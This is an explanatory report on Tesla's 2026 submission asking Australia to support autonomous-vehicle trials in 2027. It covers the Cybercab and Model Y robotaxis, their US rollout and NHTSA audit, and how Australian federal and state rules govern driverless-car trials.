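# Tesla's request for robotaxi trials in Australia in 2027

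## What did Tesla ask Australia to do?

In October 2026 Tesla, the American electric-car maker that Elon Musk runs, asked the Australian government to support a trial in 2027 of autonomous (or automated) vehicles, which can do all of the driving themselves. Tesla's commercial interest is in robotaxis, which carry paying passengers without a human driver. Earlier that year it began rolling out the Cybercab, a purpose-built robotaxi, in the United States. Australia has no national law for such cars yet, and Tesla also asked the government to speed up the one it is developing, the Automated Vehicle Safety Law (AVSL).

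Tesla made the request in a written submission to a Senate inquiry into productivity. It dated the submission 16 October, and Parliament published it on 28 October. Two days later, *Tesla wants Australian robotaxi trials in 2027* (2026), in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, quoted from each of the recommendations.

### The recommendations

Tesla's first recommendation to the federal government, as Information Age quotes it, is to "support an autonomous vehicle trial in 2027" through permits that let companies test the vehicles on public roads. The states and territories grant permits and exemptions for such tests, so federal "support" could range from a minister's encouragement to a formal role in approvals.

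Tesla's next, broader recommendation is that the federal government work with industry to approve local trials "until such time that the national regulatory framework for AVs is in place". This would be a standing arrangement, presumably open to Tesla's competitors as well. Elsewhere in the submission, Tesla says it currently expects the AVSL to take effect in 2029, so interim approvals that began in 2027 might run for two years or more.

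Tesla's remaining recommendation was that the federal government work with the states and territories to accelerate the AVSL, through "streamlined federal-state/territory coordination mechanisms" and the development of technical standards. Under the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *2024–27 National Connected and Automated Vehicle (CAV) Action Plan*, international standards now being negotiated at the United Nations will form the basis of new Australian Design Rules, the technical standards a vehicle must meet before it can be supplied in Australia. The states and territories also have to update their road traffic laws to cover people who use automated vehicles and to enable enforcement officers to deal with the vehicles at the roadside. A delay in any of these parts can delay the whole framework. The federal government can press the states to move faster, but it has much less control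 over the pace of the UN negotiations.

In its 2026 submission, Tesla complains that all this has taken too long. It wrote that the National Transport Commission, which advises Australian governments on national transport rules, first proposed a framework in 2016, and that progress today "remains fragmented and continues to face uncertain timelines". Tesla was much more patient in June 2024, when it answered a federal consultation on the proposed framework, welcomed the chance to comment and looked forward to "continued collaboration" (Tesla, 2024).

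Not everyone in the industry has criticised the pace. Richard Willder, who heads autonomous policy at the ride-hailing company Uber, told a transport summit in Brisbane in September 2025 that Australia's approach was thoughtful and would spare it from having to "tweak things months after the fact". The Driven reported his remarks in *Uber looks to self-driving vehicles in Australia after Tesla FSD launch*. Uber has its own interests here. It gave up developing self-driving technology and now offers driverless rides through partners, so it has no car of its own waiting for approval. Still, his point bears on Tesla's third recommendation, because a law passed early that then needs fixing may not save much time.

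### What the request leaves open

The recommendations, as quoted, do not specify a city or state, a vehicle, a fleet size or the length of the trial. They also do not specify whether a safety driver (a trained person who can take over the driving) would sit behind the wheel, or whether members of the public would ride as paying passengers.

These gaps matter because the possible trials differ so much. Tesla could run anything from a few Model Y cars, its midsize SUV, with an employee in the driver's seat and nobody else on board, to a fleet of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, carrying paying customers. The Cybercab fleet would raise questions about vehicle standards, passenger transport and liability that the Model Y trial would mostly avoid. Information Age notes that Tesla has been touring the Cybercab around its Australian showrooms, though it can't test it on local roads.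 The tour suggests that Tesla would eventually like to operate Cybercabs in Australia, but it doesn't show what the company would apply for in 2027.

It is also unclear whether Tesla asked for robotaxi trials specifically. Information Age used "robotaxi trials" in its headline, but the recommendation it quotes is for an "autonomous vehicle trial", a broader term. Robotaxis are a reasonable guess at the aim, given Tesla's business, but a government could grant everything in the quoted recommendation without allowing paid rides.

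### Driver assistance and driverless cars

Tesla drivers in Australia can already buy software called Full Self-Driving. Engineers and regulators distinguish it from a robotaxi using a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body, which classifies vehicles by who does the driving and who has to step in when something goes wrong.

| SAE level | Who drives | Who steps in |
|---|---|---|
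| 0: no automation | The human; the car may give warnings or brake briefly in an emergency | The human |
| 1: driver assistance | The human, while the system handles either steering or speed | The human |
| 2: partial automation | The system steers and controls speed; the human watches the road throughout | The human, at any moment and possibly without warning |
| 3: conditional automation | The system, under set conditions | The human, when the system asks |
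| 4: high automation | The system, under set conditions | The system |
| 5: full automation | The system, wherever a person could drive | The system |

"Set conditions" can mean a mapped part of a city, a type of road, a maximum speed or fair weather.

The important legal line is between levels 2 and 3. Up to level 2, the software is driver assistance, and a person has to supervise it and remains responsible for the car, even if it steers, brakes and accelerates without a mistake. From level 3 up, the vehicle has an automated driving system (ADS), which is hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without human input while switched on. A level 3 car can still hand control back to someone in the driver's seat. A robotaxi with nobody in that seat needs level 4, because it has to detect its own failures and bring itself to a safe stop.

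The levels describe how the manufacturer intends to divide the work between human and car, not how well the car drives. A very good level 2 system is still level 2 as long as its maker relies on a human to catch its errors. A level 4 prototype is still level 4 when it is tested with a safety driver. In both cases, a bystander would see a person sitting behind a wheel that turns by itself. This is one reason Tesla's silence on safety drivers makes its request hard to assess.

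The software that Tesla sells in Australia, FSD (Supervised), is a level 2 system released there in September 2025. According to The Driven, it uses cameras, maps and software to navigate most roads, while the car monitors the driver, who must be ready to take the wheel. Peter Khoury, a spokesman for the motoring organisation NRMA, reminded drivers at the launch that they would be liable for every move their car made. Drivers still had to actively supervise the system when Information Age reported on Tesla's submission more than a year later. The more than 160 million kilometres of driving with the software that Tesla cites in Australia and New Zealand were therefore driven under human supervision.

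Australia's current road laws apply to vehicles with driver assistance because a human driver remains in control, according to the National Transport Commission. FSD (Supervised) is in this category, so it could go on sale without a new law. Vehicles that can drive themselves without human input will need new laws. That includes robotaxis, even if they share much of their software with FSD (Supervised).

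The line between human and machine control is less clear on the road than in law. *‘Supervised’ self-driving cars are here*, by academics who study cities and transport, argues that FSD (Supervised) blurs that line and that Australia's licensing and road-safety frameworks were not designed for this. It proposes changes to licensing rules and safety testing, among other things. *100 days behind the wheel of a self-driving car* (Zheng, 2026) reports that Zheng and colleagues used a Model Y with the software every day for more than 100 days on Queensland roads, and that it kept making certain mistakes. With FSD (Supervised), a person is there to correct such mistakes, but a robotaxi would have to avoid them or recover from them alone.

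### What the Senate inquiry can do

Tesla sent its request to a Senate select committee, a temporary committee set up for a particular inquiry. The Senate, the upper house of the federal Parliament, created this one on 4 November 2025. Its terms of reference, on the Parliament of Australia's *Select Committee on Productivity in Australia* page, are very broad and include the history of productivity growth, population settlement, competition law, the role of the states and "the impact and opportunity of technology". In the Parliament of Australia's *Discussion paper* for people writing submissions, the committee asked how technology could improve productivity, and which regulations could be streamlined without compromising public interest or safety. Tesla's case fits under either question, although the paper does not mention automated vehicles.

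Tesla's submission is dated 16 October 2026, nearly eight months after submissions closed on 20 February. Youhorn (2025), in *Invitation to make a submission*, had warned on the committee's behalf that it might refuse late submissions unless it had granted an extension. The inquiry was still open in October only because the deadline for its final report had moved from 30 September 2026 to 31 March 2027, according to Thomson (2026) in *Bragg Urged to Simplify National Construction Code, Not Tear It Up*, an article in the property trade press.

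Publication in late October indicates that the committee accepted the submission anyway. Under the rules that Youhorn set out, an accepted submission becomes a committee document covered by parliamentary privilege, which protects the author from legal action over its contents. Acceptance does not mean that the committee has found the contents correct or that it must discuss them. The senators may take up Tesla's proposals, question the company at a hearing, or leave the matter out of their final report.

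Even a favourable recommendation would not authorise a trial. The committee cannot issue a road permit, change a vehicle standard or set the timetable for the AVSL. It can only recommend that governments do these things, and the federal government then decides how to respond. The government sometimes responds in a separate document, as it did for an earlier Senate select committee on the adoption of artificial intelligence (Australian Government, 2026).

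The productivity committee's recommendations have already met a mixed response in housing. Its interim report, released in August 2026, called for a much simpler National Construction Code, the technical rulebook for Australian buildings. Master Builders Australia's *New report identifies productivity challenges* (2026) broadly welcomed the findings on behalf of the building industry. The government was less receptive. The committee's chair, Andrew Bragg, is a senator for the opposition Liberal Party, and the two senators from the governing Labor Party, Lisa Darmanin and Michelle Ananda-Rajah, lodged their own 4,000-word comment, according to Thomson. In *Doorstop 13 August 2026* (2026), Bragg said that Clare O'Neil, the minister responsible for the code, had claimed on national radio or television that he had "gone mad" and that nobody in the building sector supported the plan. Bragg disputed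 this and named industry groups that did.

Automated vehicles are a less partisan subject than housing, and a recommendation that both sides of the committee supported would be harder for the government to dismiss. Bragg, the chair, wants to cut a code of more than 2,000 pages to about 80, which suggests he may also be sympathetic to complaints about slow regulation. But if the committee reports on 31 March, a quarter of 2027 will have passed before the government has a recommendation to answer. A trial in 2027 therefore depends much more on transport ministers, and on any state willing to issue a permit, than on the inquiry.

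### Replies so far

As of early December 2026, the federal government is not known to have replied publicly to Tesla's request, and the committee has not yet released its final report. It is less clear whether any state or territory has responded.

The most relevant official position is in the Infrastructure and Transport Ministers' Meeting's *ITMM communique 21 November 2025* (2025), which dates from 11 months before Tesla's submission. Ministers agreed that the "conditional deployment" of automated vehicles could begin in 2027, at first only in certain places, and that the rest of the country should be ready as soon as practical after that. Tesla asked for a trial in the same year. A trial tests a vehicle under a permit, while deployment puts it into ordinary use, so ministers could cite their plan as a reason either to approve trials beforehand or to make Tesla wait. The National Transport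 Commission cautions that the 2027 date depends on each state and territory updating its legislation and building the capabilities to oversee the vehicles safely.

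## What vehicles and service could Tesla bring?

Tesla could enter two robotaxis in an Australian trial, a version of its Model Y SUV and the purpose-built Cybercab. Both carry paying passengers in the United States today, and riders book them through the same app. The biggest difference for a trial is that a human can drive the Model Y but not the Cybercab.

### The Model Y and the Cybercab

The robotaxi version of the Model Y has the usual steering wheel and pedals, so in an Australian trial a safety driver could sit behind the wheel and take over whenever the software made a mistake. When Tesla opened its first robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, it put a safety monitor in the front passenger seat instead. According to Engadget's *Tesla's first Robotaxi rides kick off in Austin, Texas*, those cars also had buttons, not found in an ordinary Tesla, for making the car pull over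 or stop in its lane.

The Cybercab has two seats and no steering wheel, pedals or side mirrors. Riders can take either seat, according to Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026), but Tesla doesn't currently allow children under 13. The boot holds 572 litres, enough for a small folded wheelchair. International Business Times' *Tesla Starts Paid Cybercab Rides in Austin* (2026) reported that the car weighs 1,412 kilograms and has a battery of about 48 kilowatt-hours, both low for an electric car sold in the US. Musk has defended the two-seat layout by saying that 90% of miles are driven with one or two people in the car. Larger families wouldn't fit in a Cybercab, but the Model Y could carry them.

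An employee riding in a Cybercab could touch "Pull Over" on the screen or press a Stop button on the ceiling, but could not steer. If a state wanted a safety driver who could take control, the production Cybercab would not qualify.

However, Tesla does have some Cybercabs with steering wheels. It confirmed to the motoring press that it owned two Cybercabs photographed in New Zealand on their way to cold-weather tests at a proving ground near Queenstown. CarExpert reported that the photographs showed steering wheels in left-hand-drive cabins. A test car like that could carry a safety driver in Australia, though on the unfamiliar side of the car. Tesla also plans a Model Y without a steering wheel or pedals, Musk recently said, according to Kothari in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. A permit for a Model Y would therefore need to specify whether the car has these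 controls.

### How a ride works

A rider opens the Robotaxi app, enters a destination inside the service area shown on the map, checks the fare and waiting time, and confirms. The car waits at the pickup point for seven minutes, according to Tesla's help page, *Robotaxi*. A Cybercab opens its door when it detects the rider's phone and closes it once the rider has buckled up. The rider then taps "Start Ride". During the trip, the rider can use the app to change the destination, call support or ask the car to pull over.

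The car's driving software is FSD (Unsupervised), a level 4 system related to the FSD (Supervised) that Tesla sells in Australia. Lars Moravy, who runs vehicle engineering at Tesla, described it to a US Senate committee in February. *Testimony of Lars Moravy* (Moravy, 2026) states that Tesla trained the software on more than 6.5 billion miles (about 10.5 billion kilometres) of real driving and that the software uses an "end-to-end neural network".

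A neural network is a program that learns from examples instead of following rules that engineers write. Many self-driving systems split the work into stages, where one part identifies objects, another predicts where they will go, and a third plans the car's path. A single end-to-end network learns the whole job, from camera images to steering and speed. This can produce smoother driving in situations that no engineer thought to write a rule for. But when the car does something wrong, it is harder to find out which part of the process failed.

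Tesla also relies on cameras, while Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, adds lidar, radar and detailed maps. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and works in the dark. Radar works similarly but uses radio waves, which pass through rain and fog better than light. Detailed maps show the car where lanes, kerbs and traffic lights are before it arrives. A car with only cameras has to work out distances from images, and low sun or a dirty lens can degrade all its information about one direction. But cameras are cheap, and a company that doesn't depend on detailed maps has less to prepare before it enters a new city.

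Paxton (2026) argues in the robotics blog post *Cybercab Scale-up* that Tesla is betting on this second advantage to expand faster than Waymo. As partial evidence, Paxton points to Wayve, a company with a similar approach that once drove through 90 cities in 90 days. The bet would matter in Australia, where Tesla already has plenty of data from supervised driving on the left-hand side of the road. The software may cope with unfamiliar streets, but Tesla's driverless service still runs only inside areas that the company has chosen.

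### When the car needs help

Robotaxi companies employ remote assistants who advise a car when it meets something confusing, such as an unusual road closure. Tesla's can also drive the car. Tesla wrote in a letter to Ed Markey, a US senator who questioned seven companies about remote assistance, that its staff may "temporarily assume direct vehicle control" once every other option has failed, as quoted in Engadget's *Tesla's robotaxis are reportedly remotely driven by humans, sometimes*. They can take over only when the car is moving at about 3 km/h or less, and can then drive it at up to 16 km/h, according to Attack of the Fanboy. The other six companies told Markey that their remote staff never drive the vehicles.

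Remote help could be useful in a Cybercab, since nobody aboard can move the car out of the way. How often Tesla needs this help is unknown. None of the seven companies disclosed how often their staff intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

eWeek's *Not So Autonomous* reported that Tesla's remote operators work in Austin and in Palo Alto, California, and must have held a US driver's licence for at least three years. An Australian regulator would want to know whether someone in Texas could lawfully drive a car in Brisbane, and how the connection delay would affect their driving. May Mobility, a smaller American operator whose remote staff all work in Michigan, gave its delay as 100 to 140 milliseconds in a letter that Senator Markey's office (2026) published. A connection across the Pacific would probably be slower.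 Tesla could avoid both problems by hiring operators in Australia, but the quoted parts of its submission don't mention remote staff.

If a rider asks to stop, the Cybercab is designed to pull over as soon as it safely can, which may take longer on a highway. In an emergency, a rider can pull the door lever fully upwards, and the car should stop in its lane, though at high speed it may pull over instead. According to Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi*, a robotaxi should also stop in its lane after a collision, turn on its hazard lights and open a voice line to support staff, who will call emergency services if nobody answers.

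These are Tesla's descriptions of what the cars are meant to do. Police and fire services would need a role in planning a trial because a Cybercab stopped in a live lane has no controls an officer could use to move it, and because Tesla's support line and instructions are based on American emergency numbers.

### The rollout in the United States

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 Model Ys, each with a human monitor aboard, and took bookings only from invited customers. The cars ran from 6am to midnight, did not go to the airport and could stop running in bad weather, according to ArenaEV. Tesla also opened a ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the cars still have a human supervisor.

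Tesla began removing the monitors in Austin before expanding to Dallas and Houston in April 2026, InsideEVs reported. The first Houston zone covered about 62 square kilometres of the north-western suburbs. On 3 June Tesla said it was rolling out unsupervised cars across the Austin metropolitan area. The News International's *Tesla officially rolls out first driverless robotaxis in Austin* (2026) treated this as the start of driverless service, but it looks more like an expansion of a service Tesla had already begun.

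Tesla had built the first examples of its next robotaxi, the Cybercab, by February, and in July it released a clip of one driving itself across a factory car park. It said rides for employees were "starting soon", but some outlets wrongly reported that they had begun, according to Popa (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab car park lap isn't the real story*. Some of the later test cars carried a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. Tesla launched the Cybercab to invited guests in Austin on 3 September, and paid rides for the public began the next day. Riders told reporters that a Cybercab ride cost less than a Model Y ride on the same route.

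On 13 November, Tesla began selling the Cybercab to invited private buyers for US$29,990, with first deliveries due in Austin in December. The car will not drive without a subscription of US$299 a month, according to International Business Times' *10 Things You Must Know About Tesla's Cybercab* (2026). At those prices, five years of ownership would cost about US$47,900 before tax, insurance, charging and maintenance. Buying one is more like leasing a robotaxi long term than owning an ordinary car, because owners may use it only inside Tesla's service areas in Texas and Florida and may not earn money from it.

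As of early December 2026, Tesla runs its own service in five Texas cities (Austin, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Fort Worth) and three in Florida (Tampa, Orlando and Miami). It also runs the service in the Bay Area, with supervisors. Cybercabs operate in Austin and Dallas, and Tesla says they will start in Miami on 10 December.

The size of Tesla's Cybercab fleet in Texas depends on whether one counts the cars registered or the cars riders have logged. In *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, an article on a small technology site, Hale (2026) found that riders had logged fewer than half of the Cybercabs on the state's list.

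| Date | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 10–12 | Model Ys at the Austin launch | Kothari |
| Late August 2026 | About 420, of which some 45 were Cybercabs | Robotaxis registered in Texas | International Business Times |
| Late November 2026 | 1,107 | Cybercabs registered in Texas | Hale |
| Late November 2026 | 518 | Cybercabs logged by riders | Hale |
| 2 December 2026 | More than 1,300 | Whole fleet, from crowd-sourced and public data | Kothari |

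A registered car might be carrying passengers or parked unsold. The cars are also unevenly spread. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* that Tesla enlarged its Houston service area in late October with only 34 cars to cover it.

Distance figures need similar care. According to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026), Tesla reported 380,000 miles without a monitor aboard by late July and more than a million by 3 September. On 2 December it announced 10 million "autonomous" miles (16 million kilometres). Kothari notes that Tesla did not say whether this includes supervised rides or earlier testing, so the figure may not be comparable with the earlier ones. Growth has clearly been fast, but an Australian official would have only about six months of large-scale driverless operation and three months of paid Cybercab rides to examine.

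### The audit of the Cybercab

Tesla did not need the US government's approval before it put the Cybercab on the road. American carmakers certify that their own new models meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the national regulator, can check afterwards. Many of those standards were written decades ago for cars with drivers.

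NHTSA opened a check on 3 September, the day of the launch. Its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes the check as an "audit query" covering an estimated 1,000 cars. The query concerns the process and technical data behind Tesla's certification, including how far Tesla relied on deciding that certain standards do not apply to the Cybercab. For example, if a rule set out how a brake pedal must work, Tesla could argue that it is irrelevant to a car without a pedal, while a regulator could read it as requiring one.

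Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, saw no reasonable interpretation under which the Cybercab could comply. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who studies automated vehicle safety, expected Tesla to try a "creative interpretation" and expand quickly in the meantime. International Business Times' *NHTSA Opens Safety Audit Of Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxi* (2026) quoted both.

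Tesla could also have petitioned NHTSA. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, did so and won approval in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*).

NHTSA said in September that it had begun work on eight new rules over the previous year, covering areas such as brake pedals, windscreen wipers, lighting and mirrors, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026). It said the existing standards would stay in force until it finished. NHTSA's decision to open an audit in September suggests that some obstacles remained for the Cybercab, although Popa had in July credited a rule change in Washington with clearing the way for it.

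*Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Tesla had answered 21 questions from NHTSA by early November, but that the public version of its answers contained no information. NHTSA was still examining the car later that month and is not known to have reached a conclusion. If it rejects the certification, Tesla might have to change the car or seek an exemption. The audit covers vehicle standards, not how safely the software drives.

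None of this binds Australia, which has its own standards and import rules. But Australian officials would face a similar problem in applying rules written for human drivers, and they cannot yet read Tesla's answer to it.

### The Cybercab in Australia

Tesla has brought the Cybercab to Australia as a "static technological showcase", so Australians cannot ride in it. The car went on display at Tesla's showroom in Alexandria, Sydney, in September 2026, the first stop on a seven-city tour due to last until around Christmas. In *Look, Ma, No Hands! Tesla's Paint-Free Cybercab Tours Australia*, car reviewer Zurvas (2026) found that the touchscreen was running working software much like that in the Model 3 and Model Y.

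Tesla ran a similar tour in Japan in September, stopping in Tokyo, Osaka and Nagoya, and began another in Malaysia in late October, where visitors also could not sit inside the car, according to SoyaCincau's *Tesla Cybercab kicks off Malaysia showcase tour in Kuala Lumpur* (2026). Australia, Japan and Malaysia all drive on the left, so Tesla may be building interest in countries that do, but displaying a parked car does not show whether Tesla's software can drive there.

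Adapting the Cybercab to left-hand traffic is mostly a software problem, because the car has no steering wheel to move. Tesla already sells a right-hand-drive Model Y with FSD (Supervised) in Australia. Tesla is not known to have tested its unsupervised software on Australian roads in either vehicle. It released the Robotaxi app in Australia in December 2025, which The Driven (2025) took as a hint of global ambitions, but users cannot book rides there. CarsGuide's *'Bait and switch'* said in November that it was unclear whether the Cybercab would ever reach the country.

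Tesla has toured a vehicle in Australia before without going on to sell it there. In 2024 it brought over a left-hand-drive Cybertruck, its pickup, and displayed it in Sydney before a national tour (EFTM, 2024). Australians had been able to reserve one since 2019. On 23 October 2026, a week after the date on its Senate submission, Tesla told customers with reservations that it had dropped the right-hand-drive version and would refund their deposits, according to The Beep's *Tesla Cybertruck won't come to Australia as reservation holders get refunds*.

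### Tesla's interest and its record

Robotaxis are central to Tesla's growth plans since Musk shifted the company's focus from electric cars to AI and robotics. In November 2025, shareholders approved a pay package for Musk worth up to US$1 trillion. Its targets include a million robotaxis in operation and 10 million active subscriptions to FSD (Supervised), according to Kothari. A fleet of 1,300 is 0.13% of the robotaxi target.

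Even a large Australian service would add only a small part of the other 99.87%. A trial might be worth more to Tesla as a step towards operating outside the US and as an example to show other regulators. Australian approval could also help Tesla meet its subscription target if trying a robotaxi persuaded people to pay for the supervised software in their own cars. Tesla has made a similar request in the US, where Moravy asked Congress in testimony for a national framework for automated vehicles and changes to "outdated regulations", arguing that China would otherwise lead the industry.

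Musk's forecasts about the scale of Tesla's robotaxi service have a poor record. In April 2019 he predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. The first paid rides came six years after that prediction, in about a dozen cars with human monitors aboard. In October 2026 Musk declared victory over Waymo after Tesla's cars covered more miles than Waymo's in Austin for one week. But Lambert (2026) calculated in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Waymo was driving seven times as far as Tesla each week nationally.

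Tesla did better with the Cybercab. When Musk unveiled it in October 2024, he spoke of production before 2027 and a price below US$30,000. Tesla met the production date and, excluding the compulsory subscription, the price. An Australian government could therefore reasonably expect Tesla to have cars ready for a small trial in 2027, but it should be much more cautious about forecasts of how quickly a trial would grow into a citywide service.

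## Can a driverless car be tested on Australian roads now?

A company can test a driverless car on Australian roads today if it has permission for that particular trial. According to the Department of Infrastructure, current laws "do not allow for the use of automated vehicles on public roads", but the same web page mentions trials in Australia. The laws were written on the assumption that a human driver is responsible for the vehicle, and governments can exempt a trial from them. According to the National Transport Commission's *Automated vehicle trial guidelines* page, a vehicle can't legally operate in highly or fully automated mode on a public road "without a permit or exemption". Companies can apply for trials of any size, commercial or not, and every state and territory has helped to run some.

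A trial may need both federal permission and state or territory permission. The federal (Commonwealth) government decides whether a vehicle can enter the country and under what conditions. The states and territories decide whether it can use their roads, and they also control registration, compulsory injury insurance and passenger transport.

### Bringing in a test car

The Road Vehicle Standards Act 2018 makes the Australian Design Rules (ADRs) compulsory. A carmaker normally applies for a type approval, which covers a whole model and lets the company supply any number of cars. Each car then goes on a national register, according to the National Transport Commission's *Requirements when a vehicle with an ADS is first provided* (2024).

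A test car can enter Australia without going on the register. The Department of Infrastructure's *Guide to non-RAV entry import approvals* (2025) allows this for cars that will stay off public roads or use them only in "exceptional circumstances". These can include regular driving, as long as registration authorities or the conditions of the approval limit it. The guide's example is a manufacturer checking that a car suits Australian roads and climate. It is less clear that carrying paying passengers around a city for months would count as testing.

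The importer has to submit a plan that explains how and where it will test the car, who will operate it, and what will happen to it afterwards. It also has to justify importing more than one. *Australia*, a page on the European website Connected Automated Driving, reproduces guidance on the older import rules. That guidance expected a typical trial to involve one to three vehicles of a type, with more if the purpose required it. The current guide gives no number, but Tesla would still need a reason for importing 50 Cybercabs instead of five. It could not sell the cars while testing them, and at the end it might have to export or destroy them and send the department proof within 30 days.

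Some of the usual conditions are poorly suited to a Cybercab, which nobody drives. Only the importer's employees and contractors, or people they supervise, may drive the car on public roads, and a label showing the conditions must be visible to the driver. This need not prevent a trial, because the department can choose which conditions to impose, but officials would have to write new ones.

Trials would not have to wait until the department finishes its new technical standard for automated driving systems. The National Transport Commission noted in 2024 that existing approvals could let automated vehicles into the country for "broader trials" before then.

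### A car with no steering wheel or pedals

The ADRs cover matters such as braking, lighting and protection for people in the car, and some are written for cars with a driver using controls. The Department of Infrastructure is reviewing the rules to remove barriers to automated vehicles. In the meantime, the Cybercab would need an approval that permits the parts that don't comply.

The department may require the importer of a test car that will use public roads either to declare that the car complies with the "safety related" ADRs or to show that the state's registration authority supports the plan in principle. The state may then refuse to register a car that doesn't comply. A missing brake pedal therefore doesn't rule out a trial, but both the federal and state governments may have to accept it.

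Queensland's Department of Transport and Main Roads reported in its *DTMR Response to the NTC's Review of the Guidelines* (2020) that the biggest challenge for companies wanting to use public roads had been vehicle standards unrelated to the automated driving system. Small driverless shuttle buses failed many of them. The department found it fairly easy to work around failures that concerned the driver, such as the rules on steering columns and instrument panels, but much harder to work around those that concerned the occupants, such as the rules on seatbelts, head restraints and impact protection. It was worried about what would happen to the people inside if another vehicle hit a shuttle, not about how well the shuttles drove themselves.

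If other states take the same view, the Cybercab's missing steering wheel may matter less to them than its crash protection. Tesla designed the car to American standards, which differ from Australia's, and the American regulator has not finished auditing Tesla's claim that the car meets them. The Queensland department also found that applicants often could not produce enough evidence of earlier tests, sometimes because the documents didn't exist. Tesla should find this easier, as the manufacturer, than a council using a borrowed shuttle.

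Tesla has separately asked the Australian government to accept American standards. In a letter to the transport minister, *Australian Design Rules Harmonisation Review 2024-25* (2025), Tesla complained that carmakers had to document compliance with more than 100 ADRs. It proposed letting them choose among UN, American, Japanese and other recognised standards for each component and certify compliance themselves. The letter was mostly about electric cars and trucks and did not mention robotaxis. But the change would also help the Cybercab, because Tesla could then rely in Australia on the same self-certification that the American regulator is now questioning. Tesla doesn't need the change to run a trial, since a test approval can already allow some departures from the ADRs.

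### What an applicant must show

Once a company has a car it can use, it needs a trial permit from the state. All states and territories base their requirements on the National Transport Commission's *Guidelines for trials of automated vehicles in Australia* (2023). The commission wrote the guidelines with Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand transport agencies, and updated them in 2025. Victoria has its own version. The guidelines aren't law, but road agencies turn them into permit conditions, and a company that breaks those conditions can lose its permit.

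An applicant must explain the trial's purpose and location, what the technology does, and how the company will deal with traffic, the public and the emergency services. It must also show that it has suitable insurance. The principle is that anyone injured by a trial vehicle should be no worse off than if a human had been driving.

The main document is a safety management plan. It lists the risks to passengers and other road users and how the company will reduce them. It also covers hacking, system failures, the training of drivers and remote operators, and what the car does when it leaves the conditions it was designed for. The company should describe any testing it has done on a closed track, and the state may accept results from abroad. If a criterion doesn't apply, the company can explain why. For example, a car with no human driver doesn't need a procedure for handing control back to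 one.

A human driver must be in the vehicle by default, although a state can grant an exemption. To get one, a company has to show how it will manage without a person as a backup. Companies that do use a driver have to show how they will keep that person alert, since watching a car that rarely makes mistakes is dull.

Tesla's regular software updates could complicate a trial, because a change that substantially alters how the vehicle performs requires a review of the safety plan and possibly a new approval. Tesla would need to agree with the state beforehand on which updates are substantial enough to require a review.

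The reporting rules are fairly strict. The company must report a "serious incident" within 24 hours and send a full report, with data from the car, within seven days. Serious incidents include any crash involving a trial vehicle and any breach of the law, such as speeding or running a red light. Each month the company must also report near misses, complaints, and occasions when a human took over in an emergency. But road agencies keep commercially sensitive information confidential, and the report at the end of a trial can be a high-level summary. A state that wants the public to see how Tesla's cars performed would be wise to make publishing the results a condition of the permit.

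A trial can charge fares. The guidelines list taxi and ridesharing operations as possibilities, but they are not meant for "large-scale commercial deployment", and they don't specify how many cars would count as that. The state sets the size of the fleet and a time limit, which it can usually extend. Tesla could therefore run a small paid service as a trial, and the state would have to decide when the service no longer counted as a trial.

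### How the states differ

In *Global Guide to Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's survey of eight countries, Tanenblatt, Dorman and colleagues (2026) say the main obstacle to widespread use of automated vehicles in Australia is the need to harmonise eight sets of state and territory traffic law. Having separate laws can make a trial easier, because Tesla needs only one willing state.

| | New South Wales | Victoria | Queensland | South Australia |
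|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Trial provisions added in 2017 | Special permit for automated driving systems | Existing powers to grant exemptions | Trial law passed in 2016 |
| Who decides | The minister, who can delegate | The state transport authority | The transport department, with the council's support | The minister, with a departmental advisory committee |
| Safety case | Safety management plan | Safety management plan under Victoria's own guidelines | Safety management plan and crash-risk assessment of the route | Safety management plan under the national guidelines |
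| Insurance | Injury cover, plus at least A$20 million in public liability | Injury cover and public liability | At least A$20 million, with the state named on the policy | Suitable cover under the national guidelines |
| Human aboard | Yes, unless the minister decides otherwise | Not always | Yes, unless exempted | Yes, unless exempted |

In New South Wales, the *Transport Legislation Amendment (Automated Vehicle Trials and Innovation) Act 2017 No 41* lets the minister approve a trial on named roads or on every road in the state, add conditions at any time, and end the trial for any reason. The minister can also consider approvals in other states, so a permit elsewhere might help Tesla in Sydney, though the minister would not have to follow it.

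Unless the minister waives the requirement, a supervisor must ride in the vehicle and hold a full Australian licence or another licence that the minister accepts. The supervisor must be able to take control "or to stop the trial vehicle in an emergency". On a plain reading, the word "or" might let a Tesla employee supervise a Cybercab even though they can only stop the car, not steer it. However, the minister has to approve each supervisor and could insist on more.

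Many laws place duties on "the driver", which is a problem if a car doesn't have one. New South Wales' *Road Transport Act 2013* lets the minister specify who counts as the driver of a trial vehicle, which can be the supervisor, the company or "no person". If the minister chose "no person", it might be hard to fine anyone when a robotaxi ran a red light, so the minister seems more likely to name the company when nobody aboard is in charge.

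In Victoria, the company that holds the permit is legally the driver while the car drives itself, according to Transport Victoria's *Automated vehicles*. The person supervising has duties like those of someone teaching a learner driver. VicRoads' *Automated Driving System (ADS) permit scheme* (2018) states that the permit holder is responsible for any offences in automated mode, while the human is responsible for those committed in manual driving. A theft, a carjacking or tampering with the driving system suspends the permit automatically.

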